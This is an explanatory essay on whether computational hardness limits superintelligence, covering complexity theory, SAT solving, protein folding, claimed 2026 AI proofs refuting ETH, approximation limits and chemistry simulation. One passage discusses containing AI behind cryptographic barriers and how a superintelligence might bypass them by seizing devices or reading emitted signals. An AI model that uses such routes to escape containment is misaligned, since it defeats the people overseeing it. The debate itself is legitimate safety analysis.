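score = sum over all computable environments of 2⁻ᴷ × V

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

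This ceiling does not tell us which particular things an agent could do. An environment that includes human bodies, in enough detail for ageing to occur, presumably takes far more than a thousand bits to describe, so its weight in the sum is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. An agent could fail at everything it tried on Earth and lose less than that from its score. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI systems that have to be useful in ours. They add that a more specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks.

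AIXI would do better on Earth than its score alone guarantees, because it learns from observation which world it is in. But it could halt ageing only if some available series of actions would do so, and we cannot tell from its definition whether such a series exists. Similarly, "always play the best move" defines a perfect chess player, but nobody can work out from that definition whether White can force a win.

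### What follows for ageing

Whether a superintelligence could halt the rise of human death rates with age is a single question, so undecidability does not apply to it. Chemical reactions can probably carry out any computation in principle, in which case no program can predict what every possible mixture of chemicals will eventually do. This limit matters little for medicine, because a human body is finite and a doctor wants to know what a treatment will do within a century or so, not whether some process in the body will ever stop. A superintelligence would also need only one treatment that works, not a method that gives the right verdict on every conceivable treatment.

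Incompleteness is no more of an obstacle. It limits what can be proved from a set of axioms, and nobody shows that a drug works by proving it from axioms. Doctors accepted penicillin because patients who received it recovered. If a treatment stopped death rates from rising with age, the evidence for it would also come from the people who took it.

Logic doesn't forbid a cure, but it doesn't show that one exists either. If we cap the size of the molecules and the number of doses, there are finitely many drug treatments, and a program could list them all. The list would be far too long to test one by one, so a superintelligence would need a faster way to search it.

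## Why are problems that are proved hard still solved in practice?

Complexity theorists study which problems have shortcuts that spare a program from trying every possibility. They have strong reasons to think that thousands of practical problems, such as planning delivery routes, have no fast method that works every time. Companies and laboratories still solve many of these problems every day, because they don't need a method that good. This weakens the argument, made by some writers, that even a superintelligence could do little better than people at such tasks.

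### P, NP and NP-hardness

Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. There are 181,440 possible round trips for 10 cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20, so comparing them all soon becomes impractical.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because a program can check a proposed trip by adding up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

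A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT. Given a list of conditions, called clauses, such as "A is true or B is false", the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is met. In 3-SAT, no clause has more than three variables. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed how to translate every problem in NP into SAT. Others then translated SAT into further problems, including the traveling salesman problem. That translation turns a list of clauses into a map that has a short enough round trip exactly when the clauses have a solution. A fast method for planning round trips would therefore give a fast method for SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

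So the salesman's problem probably has no fast method, but this claim is narrower than it sounds:

- It is about methods that work on every possible map, however contrived.
- Only the very shortest trip counts, and one that is 1% longer is a failure.
- It describes how the work grows as the number of cities increases without limit, and implies nothing about a map of 50 cities.
- It applies to ordinary computers. Researchers doubt that quantum computers could solve NP-hard problems quickly, but that is a separate conjecture.
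- It assumes that P and NP differ.

"Fast" is also a technical term here, meaning "in polynomial time." A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as fast but is useless for ten cities, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps doesn't count as fast but can handle thirty cities in seconds.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues, which Guerzhoy rebutted, is similarly limited, because it is about learning from every possible source of examples rather than from human behaviour in particular.

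### Naam's argument

In 2014 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that an AI would not improve itself into something godlike overnight, because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His example was computational chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than when the field began in the 1950s. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, doubling the size of the problem quadruples the work. Naam wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind also grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself.

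The 70% figure makes little sense, since the team had just built something twice as intelligent as itself. The writer Gwern Branwen adds, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam's follow-up post used a better model, in which designers at level 1 can build an AI at level 2. If a designer's effort is proportional to its level, the square law implies that this AI can build one at level 2.8, which can build one at level 3.4, and the levels approach 4. But this model holds the hardware fixed, as Branwen points out. If each generation also had twice as much hardware as the last, and effort grew in proportion to hardware, there would be no ceiling.

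Branwen also reconstructs the broader argument that complexity makes AI weak, and accepts that the conclusion follows from its premises but considers each premise questionable or false. According to the argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse. Any agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent would solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems would earn it only slightly more, and slightly higher earnings would make little difference in the long run. Each AI would therefore have little effect, and so would all of them together.

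### Hard problems that computers solve

Whether most tasks are NP-hard matters less than whether agents meet the hard cases, need exact answers, and cannot change the problem. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet Branwen cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities, where the number of possible round trips has more than 386,000 digits.

Mathematicians found the shortest trip without listing every possible one. They first solved an easier problem that dropped some of the rules, for instance by allowing several separate loops. The best solution to that problem can't be longer than the shortest real trip, so its length is a lower bound. They then put rules back until the bound equaled the length of a trip they had already found, which proved that no shorter one existed.

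Such bounds also show how good an approximate answer is. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world and proved that its length was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, without needing to know the shortest route.

SAT solvers, the programs that engineers use to check chip designs and look for security flaws, do even better on some enormous inputs. A typical solver picks a value for one variable and works out which values that forces for others. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the cause as a new clause to avoid repeating the mistake. Branwen quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for planning problems translated into SAT. One problem, about scheduling satellites, had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses, and Rintanen's program found a plan in 14.5 seconds without undoing any choices.

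SAT solvers can fail on a random formula with fewer than a thousand variables if it has about 4.3 clauses per variable. Planning problems are easier because one decision usually settles many others. No theory fully explains which large formulas are easy, so engineers find out by running the solver.

We have a better explanation for the simplex method. Companies use it for linear programming, which finds the best plan under limits such as a budget or a number of machines. Linear programming is in P, so it isn't NP-hard. The simplex method is fast in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs on which it takes exponentially many steps. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this gap with *smoothed analysis*, in which an opponent chooses the worst input and then small random errors change each number in it. They proved that a version of the simplex method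 then takes only polynomially many steps on average. The bad inputs depend on such exact numbers that small random changes usually make them easy to solve, and real data usually contain some noise.

### Faster machines and better methods

The premise that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems is correct for brute-force search. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem with n variables, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more variables in the same time. Walsh likewise argues that even exponential improvements in AI cannot overcome computational complexity.

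Branwen replies that an AI could get more hardware and use it more efficiently. How much this helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a thousand times more computing power can handle a problem about 32 times larger. If it doubles with each added variable, the same increase allows only about ten more variables. Branwen writes that any one of his objections would destroy Naam's argument, but more hardware alone would not overcome exponential growth.

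A better method helps much more. The best known methods for 3-SAT take roughly 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables in the worst case. They can solve any problem with about 250 variables in the time it takes to try every combination for 100. Methods that exploit the structure of particular inputs have no such guarantee, but they let solvers handle millions of variables.

A superintelligence would presumably compete with people by finding better methods. In a passage Branwen quotes, Scott Aaronson notes that if P and NP differ, this limits human brains as well as computers, so we can learn nothing from it about the gap between them. To defeat humanity, machines would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

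### What a small advantage is worth

Chess shows how much a better heuristic can achieve. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size takes exponential time. But people play on a board of 64 squares, and a program can beat them without playing perfectly.

Branwen compares Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings, 3358 and 2882, imply that Komodo would score about 94% per game. If no game ended in a draw, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A modest advantage at each move becomes a large one over a game and a near-certain win over a match. Branwen also gives the example of a shipping company, which would gain a lot by cutting the last 1–2% of waste from its routes because its profit margin is only a few per cent.

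The same reasoning applies to any contest, including breaking into a network that people defend or outbidding other investors. It doesn't apply to problems like ageing, where success depends on nature rather than on beating rivals, and we can rarely use complexity theory to work out how far present abilities are from solving them.

Small gains can also add up. An investor who earns one percentage point more than the market each year will have about twice as much as other investors after seventy years. An AI that works well can be copied, whereas producing another human Go champion means training a talented child for about fifteen years. These points weaken the last steps of the argument, though they don't show how fast any particular AI would improve.

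### Protein folding

Naam also wrote that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult", and biologists have since made major progress on this problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its shape by trying every arrangement. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

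The NP-hardness proofs concern simplified models of protein folding. In the best known, the HP model, each amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The chain of amino acids lies on a grid and may not cross itself. A fold scores one point for each pair of H's that sit side by side on the grid without being neighbours on the chain. The task is to find the fold with the highest score, which stands for the lowest energy. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid. Their proof takes a set of objects to be packed into bins and constructs a chain that can reach a given score exactly when the objects fit. Another team proved the same for a two-dimensional grid that year, and similar proofs for other models had been appearing since 1993.

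These proofs are about finding the exact optimum for every possible chain, of any length. Biologists don't need a method that general or that exact. Most of the proteins they study have a few hundred amino acids, and evolution favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, because a cell can't use a protein that folds too slowly. A chain that encodes a difficult packing problem would probably not fold into its best shape in a cell either.

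AlphaFold takes advantage of this. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured. It also compares each new protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together as proteins evolve, they are often in contact in the folded protein, so the comparison provides clues to the shape.

In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold took part in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein backbone was about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was about three times as large. Google DeepMind and its partners have since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

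AlphaFold is consistent with the NP-hardness proofs because it doesn't find the best fold for every possible chain of H and P beads, which nobody needs it to do. It still lacks some things biologists want. It usually predicts one shape, though many proteins switch between several, and it doesn't show how the protein folds into that shape. It gave confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches have no fixed shape. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it often misses the effect of changing a single amino acid. Newer systems address some of these gaps. None of the gaps follows from NP-hardness, so the proofs would not have helped anyone predict in 2014 what AlphaFold could do or where it would fall short.

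### The case for taking hardness seriously

On Reddit, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, accepted most of Branwen's technical points but replied that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. One example is working out who would win a game of Go from a random position if both sides played perfectly. The commenter wouldn't be surprised if a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy could not do this before the heat death of the universe. An AI could still easily beat every human player, because people can't work it out either.

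lazygraduatestudent also warned that designing intelligent systems may be so hard that even a human-level AI is bad at it. If people took fifty years to build such an AI, it might need another hundred to double its own ability. Complexity theory doesn't rule this out, so refuting Naam's argument does not show that an AI would improve itself quickly.

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, goes further in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that intelligence has no technical definition from which anyone could calculate what a superintelligence could do, while hardness has a precise one that applies to every program, however clever. He therefore wants people who worry about AI to build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. He also expects AI systems to run into enough hard problems in the ordinary world to be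 contained even without such barriers.

Cryptographers choose problems that they believe to be hard in almost every case, a stronger requirement than NP-hardness, and they deliberately generate difficult instances. lazygraduatestudent imagines two people who communicate over a wire, using devices that can run only a text editor and a cipher. If the cipher is sound, a superintelligence could not read the messages without getting hold of a device. Branwen replies in the same discussion that an attacker would do that, or pick up signals that the devices give off.

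Adams's second claim is much weaker. His examples of hard problems are the traveling salesman problem, SAT, and choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag with a weight limit. Computers routinely solve large cases of all three. Problems in ordinary life are often easier than the worst case because nobody designed them to be difficult. Adams is right that people should define what they claim a superintelligence could do, but to show that it couldn't do something, he would need a hardness result for that task.

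### Has AI overturned a hardness conjecture?

Hardness claims also depend on unproved conjectures, and one of the best known may have been disproved in 2026. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Researchers have steadily reduced the worst-case running time for 3-SAT from 2ⁿ steps to about 1.31ⁿ, and ETH implies that the base can never go below some number greater than 1. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines ETH as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no ordinary program solves every 3-SAT problem in 2ᶜⁿ steps, ignoring factors that are polynomial in the input's length.

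On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the method eventually beats 2ᶜⁿ for every c. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is about 0.97 for a million variables, and still 0.3 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables.

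The reason can be seen in Anthropic's method, which *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) analyses in detail. The method converts the formula into a network of tables, each sharing some bits with every other table. It then merges groups of tables, rewriting the links between them so that each merger takes less computation, and repeats the process. Each extra round reduces the exponent by only a constant factor but requires squaring the number of tables.

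Majdoddin, whose preprint was written with Claude, estimates that the method would beat existing ones on general 3-SAT only above 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Even for formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For formulas with fewer than about 2^(10.9 billion) variables, OpenAI's main method tries every combination of values.

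The refutation is very probably correct, though independent reviewers have not reported a verdict. Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. According to the Czech news site Root.cz, in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker running time than its paper, but this is still enough to refute ETH. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof and compared it with the printed one. Lean checks the logic whoever wrote it, so this is less worrying than the headline suggests, but people still need to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one claimed.

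Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years. On 28 November Novaknown wrote that no human had yet confirmed either proof. The same day John D. Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that a simpler refutation had appeared. Specialists already describe the result differently. Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers only to preprints that claim to refute it.

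If the refutation holds, some other problems also have faster methods in theory, including vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a faster method for dividing a network into separate groups by adding or removing as few links as possible. But *Monotone Local Search* identifies several problems, whose solutions must form a connected piece, for which no such method is evident.

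Hundreds of published results assumed ETH, but many need only a small correction. Brunner and colleagues return to a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no method solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power nᶜ steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new methods don't contradict the conjecture. If it is true, the known limits on colouring maps, planning routes and many other tasks still hold with very slightly smaller exponents.

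Refuting ETH would not show that P = NP. For a million variables, a method that takes n³ steps needs about 2⁶⁰ steps, while the exponent in the new bound is still close to a million even if C is only 1. The result doesn't directly break existing encryption, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which summarises a report in *WIRED*. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

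This episode suggests something about AI mainly because AI systems found the proofs. If the proofs are correct, these systems settled a question that had been open for 27 years, which is useful evidence about their mathematical ability that neither ETH nor its refutation could have provided.

The other recent claim concerns quantum computers. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers achieve enormous speed-ups only on problems with special structure. They considered a computer that can learn about a hidden string of bits only by querying it. Their conjecture implies that if a quantum method needs T queries, an ordinary program can closely estimate its result for most strings using a number of queries polynomial in T.

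In a revised version of their report, Genewein and colleagues cite a proposed proof of this conjecture by Turturean (2026), also formalised in Lean. Specialists still need to check it. If it holds, a superintelligence with a quantum computer could not solve problems on typical unstructured strings with exponentially fewer queries than a classical computer needs. It could still break ciphers that depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, because the quantum method for factoring exploits a repeating pattern. The conjecture would not limit its simulations of molecules either, because chemists already know the equations that govern a molecule and don't have to discover them by querying hidden bits.

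## Which hardness results still hold when approximate answers are allowed?

A nearly perfect answer often takes much less computation than a perfect one. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and by June researchers had shown that any better trip would be less than 0.01% shorter. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, proving that no better trip existed took until May 2004, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. The route did not change in that time, so a delivery company would have had no reason to wait for the proof.

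This is why Genewein and colleagues suspect that hardness theorems reveal little about what a superintelligence could do. They argue that a useful theorem would have to concern problems that are hard to solve and have no good approximate solutions, and they consider the theory of such problems much more limited. But computer scientists have many such theorems, some with exact thresholds. Their main weakness is that nearly all of them are about the worst case.

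### How close a fast method can get

If the direct route between two cities is never longer than a detour through a third, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a round trip through all the cities that is at most 50% longer than the shortest. It starts with the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the best round trip, because removing one leg from that trip still leaves every city connected. The method then pairs up the cities where an odd number of roads meet and links each pair, adding at most half the length of the best trip. A traveller can then drive along every road and added link once and return to the start, and skipping cities already visited never makes the journey longer.

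If the distances can be any numbers, no fast method can offer such a guarantee unless P = NP. It is NP-hard to decide whether a network has a round trip that follows its links and visits each point once. Take a network of 1,000 points, and set the distance at 1 for each linked pair and a billion for every other pair. If the network has such a trip, the shortest route has length 1,000. If not, every route uses at least one unlinked pair and is longer than a billion. A fast method whose routes were never more than a million times the shortest length could therefore be used to decide whether the trip exists. Replacing the billion with a larger number rules out larger factors in the same way.

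Air fares can behave a little like this, since a direct flight sometimes costs more than two connecting flights. But a salesman who doesn't mind passing through the same airport twice can drop the rule against repeat visits, which made the problem hard to approximate. He can then take the cheaper connection, and the 50% guarantee applies again if fares are the same in both directions.

The best-known threshold is for MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight ways to set them, so random settings satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. A simple program can always satisfy at least this share by fixing the variables one at a time and never letting the average fall. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that no fast method can guarantee any larger share unless P = NP, even for formulas whose clauses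 can all be satisfied together.

Håstad built on the PCP theorem of 1992. An ordinary translation of an NP problem into clauses might turn a "no" into a formula in which all but one of the clauses can be satisfied, and an approximate method could easily mistake it for one that can be fully satisfied. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite the evidence for a "yes" so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. If the true answer is "no", any supposed evidence fails a fixed share of these spot checks. Turning the checks into clauses gives a formula in which a fixed share of clauses must fail, and Håstad found the checks that make this share as large as possible.

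Other problems have very different thresholds:

| Problem | What a known fast method guarantees | What none can guarantee unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable items that fit in a bag | within any chosen percentage of the best | the exact best |
| Shortest round trip on a flat map | within any chosen percentage | the exact best |
| Shortest round trip, if detours never save distance | at most 50% longer | at most about 0.8% longer |
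| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the clauses that can be satisfied | any larger share |
| Largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people | very little | within a factor of n^0.99 |
| Shortest round trip, arbitrary distances | no fixed factor | any fixed factor |

Adams expected problems like those in the first two rows to contain AI systems.

For many other problems, the exact threshold depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns colouring the points of a network. Each link has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, finding it is easy, because one can colour a single point and follow the rules from there. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where almost all the rules can be satisfied from those where hardly any can. *New series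 of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes four papers that together went about halfway to a proof.

One affected problem is to divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. Håstad's work ruled out guarantees above about 94.1%, and the conjecture would lower that limit to 87.8%. If the conjecture is true, similar methods are also the best possible for a huge family of problems about satisfying as many constraints as possible.

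On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a claimed proof of the conjecture, along with hundreds of other results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that experts were "pretty sure" it was a proof because it came with a Lean certificate, but that apparently nobody had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had long worked towards a proof herself and found much of the text unclear. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of an AI proof.

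If the proof is correct, theorists know precisely how well fast methods can approximate a large class of problems in the worst case. But Rintanen's program satisfied all 70 million clauses of its satellite problem, not just 7/8 of them. This is consistent with Håstad's theorem, because his hard formulas come from an elaborate translation and look nothing like a satellite schedule. To use such a theorem to argue that a task is beyond a superintelligence, someone would have to show that the task contains formulas like Håstad's.

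### Problems that are hard for typical inputs

A stronger result would show that a problem is hard for most inputs, not only for a few contrived ones. Theorists have not derived this from P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) lists as one of the field's fundamental questions how often hard problems are hard. There is good evidence, though, that some problems are hard for particular distributions of inputs.

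Large 3-SAT formulas with randomly chosen clauses almost always have a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost never do above that. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed that for random formulas with, for example, ten clauses per variable, even the shortest proof that no solution exists is almost always exponentially long, if it is the kind of proof that standard SAT solvers use. Their theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it covers only that kind of proof.

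Near the threshold, random 3-SAT is hard on average, and SAT solvers can fail to find an exact solution, but approximate solutions are still usually easy to find. A simple program can usually satisfy all but a small fraction of the clauses by repeatedly picking an unsatisfied clause and changing the value of one of its variables.

Allowing approximate answers helps less with the *planted clique* problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will probably have a little over thirty members. If 200 people chosen at random are then all introduced to one another, their group is far too large to have arisen by chance, so the network contains enough information to identify it. An exhaustive search would find it, but there are about 10¹⁹² possible groups of forty to check. Fast methods succeed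 once the hidden group has roughly a thousand members, the square root of the population. Well below that size, researchers have found no fast method after decades of trying, and they have proved that several broad families of methods fail.

This matters for science because finding a faint pattern in a large table of measurements can be a mathematically similar problem. A superintelligence might have data that contain the answer and still be unable to extract it. However, this difficulty depends on the rest of the data being random, and real data usually have other structure that a program could use. More or better measurements also tend to strengthen a pattern until fast methods can find it, and in those cases a scientist can still make the discovery by collecting more data.

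Cryptographers can quickly generate new problems that are hard to solve but whose answers they already know. A computer can choose two random 1,024-bit prime numbers and multiply them almost instantly, but no known method can recover the primes from the product in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers. In 2020, a team factored an 829-bit number, which took about 2,700 years of single-core processor time, spread over many machines.

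A nearly correct key is useless, because one wrong bit in the key of a modern cipher turns the message into gibberish. Breaking a sound cipher is therefore close to the kind of task Genewein and colleagues ask for, one that is hard for typical inputs and has no useful approximations. This hardness would also stop attackers who look for shortcuts, whereas the energy needed to try every key limits only brute-force search.

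However, nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Newer ciphers use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that solving random cases of certain lattice problems is at least as hard as approximately solving the hardest cases of a related problem. Such links between the hardest cases and typical ones are rare, but nobody has proved that the approximate problem is itself hard.

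Aaronson mentions a recent result about finding the grid point closest to a given target. Even approximate answers are hard to find when the permitted error grows as a power of the number of dimensions. But the ciphers' security depends on the difficulty of finding much cruder approximations, where the error factor is at least about the number of dimensions. Theorists have strong reasons to believe that approximations this crude are not NP-hard, so the missing proof of security would have to rest on something other than NP-hardness. Assumptions about particular schemes can also fail. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found cryptographic weaknesses with Claude.

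### Can anyone predict how good an approximation will be?

Genewein and colleagues suggest that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation is possible, and what resources it would take, may be to find approximations and run them. If so, we could not use theory to predict whether a superintelligence would find a good enough approximation. They base this mainly on the mathematics of compression.

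The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that generates it, the same measure that AIXI's score applies to environments. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No program can calculate the complexity of every string, because that would require determining which shorter programs eventually stop.

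A shorter description may still capture part of a string. Kolmogorov's structure function measures how much:

h(a) = the smallest value of log₂(size of S)

where S ranges over the sets of strings that contain the given string and that a program of at most a bits can list. The function gives the number of bits still needed to pick out the string once a description of a bits has narrowed down the possibilities.

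For example, take a string of 1,000 bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest are coin tosses. With almost no description, about 1,000 bits remain to be specified. If a 50-bit program can express the rule "every second bit is 0", including it reduces the remainder to 500. The other bits have no pattern, so each further bit of description saves only one bit, and the remainder reaches zero when the description is about 550 bits long. Someone who kept only the rule and guessed the other bits would get about 750 of the 1,000 right.

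Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi proved in 2004 that, within some simple constraints, this curve can take almost any shape that falls as the description grows. For another string, the sudden drop might not come until the rule is 400 bits long, and testing every rule of up to 399 bits would give no hint of it. No program can calculate the curve for every string. Running all programs from the shortest upwards gives better and better estimates, but some programs never stop, so in general we can't rule out a better description turning up later. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI systems are unpredictable in the same way, because predicting data well is equivalent to compressing it well.

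This argument is sound against a universal method for forecasting approximations, but much weaker for any particular task. Like the halting problem, it concerns all possible strings, and people have often worked out the answer for the cases they care about. The 7/8 threshold for MAX-3SAT is an exact limit, known in advance, on the approximation any fast method can guarantee. The researchers who studied the Swedish tour could not have known beforehand how good a route Helsgaun would find, but their lower bound showed that the gap left for improvement was small. Eurasia Review recommends that practical systems report such a gap whenever they offer a plan.

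We can also predict how well data will compress if we know how they were generated. For fair coin tosses, information theory gives an exact limit. A file that reproduces 89% of the tosses correctly needs at least about half a bit per toss, whatever the compression method.

However, the difficulty can remain even if we consider only programs that print the string within a set time. A computer can then find the shortest one by trying them all, but this may take far too long. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most cryptography relies on, exist if and only if calculating the length of the shortest such program is hard for a noticeable share of random strings. So if cryptography is secure, some of the unpredictability remains for real computers. We don't know whether it affects tasks such as designing a drug. Genewein and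 colleagues consider it an open problem to determine which classes of problem have good approximations, and how to predict their quality for a given amount of computing power.

### Simulating molecules and materials

Chemistry is a good test case because the equation is known but the exact solution is out of reach. The Schrödinger equation determines how electrons behave in a molecule or crystal, but every electron affects every other, so one can't solve it for each electron separately. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid with just ten points in each direction, a full description of their joint state has 10⁸⁴ entries, far too many to store.

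Finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons is also hard in general, on standard assumptions. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that the problem is QMA-hard, which is roughly the counterpart of NP-hard for quantum computers, so even a quantum computer probably can't solve it quickly for every arrangement of electrons and external fields.

The theorem already allows a small error, but that error must be an ever smaller fraction of the total energy as the system grows. The quantum PCP conjecture is that the problem stays hard even when the error may be some fixed fraction of the total energy. For a crystal in which particles affect only their near neighbours, a fixed error per particle is much easier to achieve. A program can cut the crystal into blocks, solve each one separately and ignore the interactions across the cuts. Larger blocks give smaller errors. For a given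 block size, the work grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, though each block may still take a great deal of computation.

As with protein folding, the hard cases are unlike the ones that occur in nature. Schuch and Verstraete's proof uses magnetic fields that encode a computation by varying from place to place. And if a real material can't reach its lowest-energy state in any reasonable time, chemists usually care more about the state it does reach.

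In practice, most researchers use density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density, a single number at each point in space. In principle this loses nothing, but there is no known practical, exact formula for the term that describes how electrons avoid each other. Schuch and Verstraete showed that a fast and exact formula covering every case would make their hard problems easy, so it almost certainly doesn't exist. Researchers therefore approximate the term, and the accuracy of their results depends on how good the approximation is.

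In 2023, a computational physicist argued that such errors restrict what even a superintelligence could design without experiments. The example was the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines the colour of an LED, among other things. The simplest version of DFT often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. Even the most careful form of GW, a more accurate method, was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond. The physicist concluded that no existing method could guarantee 1% accuracy for an arbitrary material.

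More computing power helps less than one might hope, even with methods that run in polynomial time. The work grows with the cube of the number of electrons for simple density functional theory (DFT) and with the fourth power for GW. A machine that needs one minute for 100 electrons with DFT would need about two years for 10,000. On the physicist's assumptions, GW would take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000.

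Machine learning has since improved these calculations, but unevenly. In 2025 Meta released a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules, which researchers use to train models that predict the results with a tiny fraction of the computation. Such models inherit the errors of the DFT calculations they learn from. Also in 2025, Microsoft trained a neural network called Skala on more accurate calculations for small molecules, to supply the missing term in DFT itself. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its typical error was about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual target for chemical accuracy. An error of this size in the energy barrier of a reaction still changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about five. Success with small molecules also doesn't guarantee accurate band gaps.

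The physicist had accepted that this kind of progress was possible but maintained that there is a hard mathematical limit on accuracy in finite time. A critic replied that a particular case may still be easy, and that proving a task intractable in one model only means an AI must find a way outside that model. The physicist answered that some tasks really are impossible, and that anyone who claims an AI could do something has to show how.

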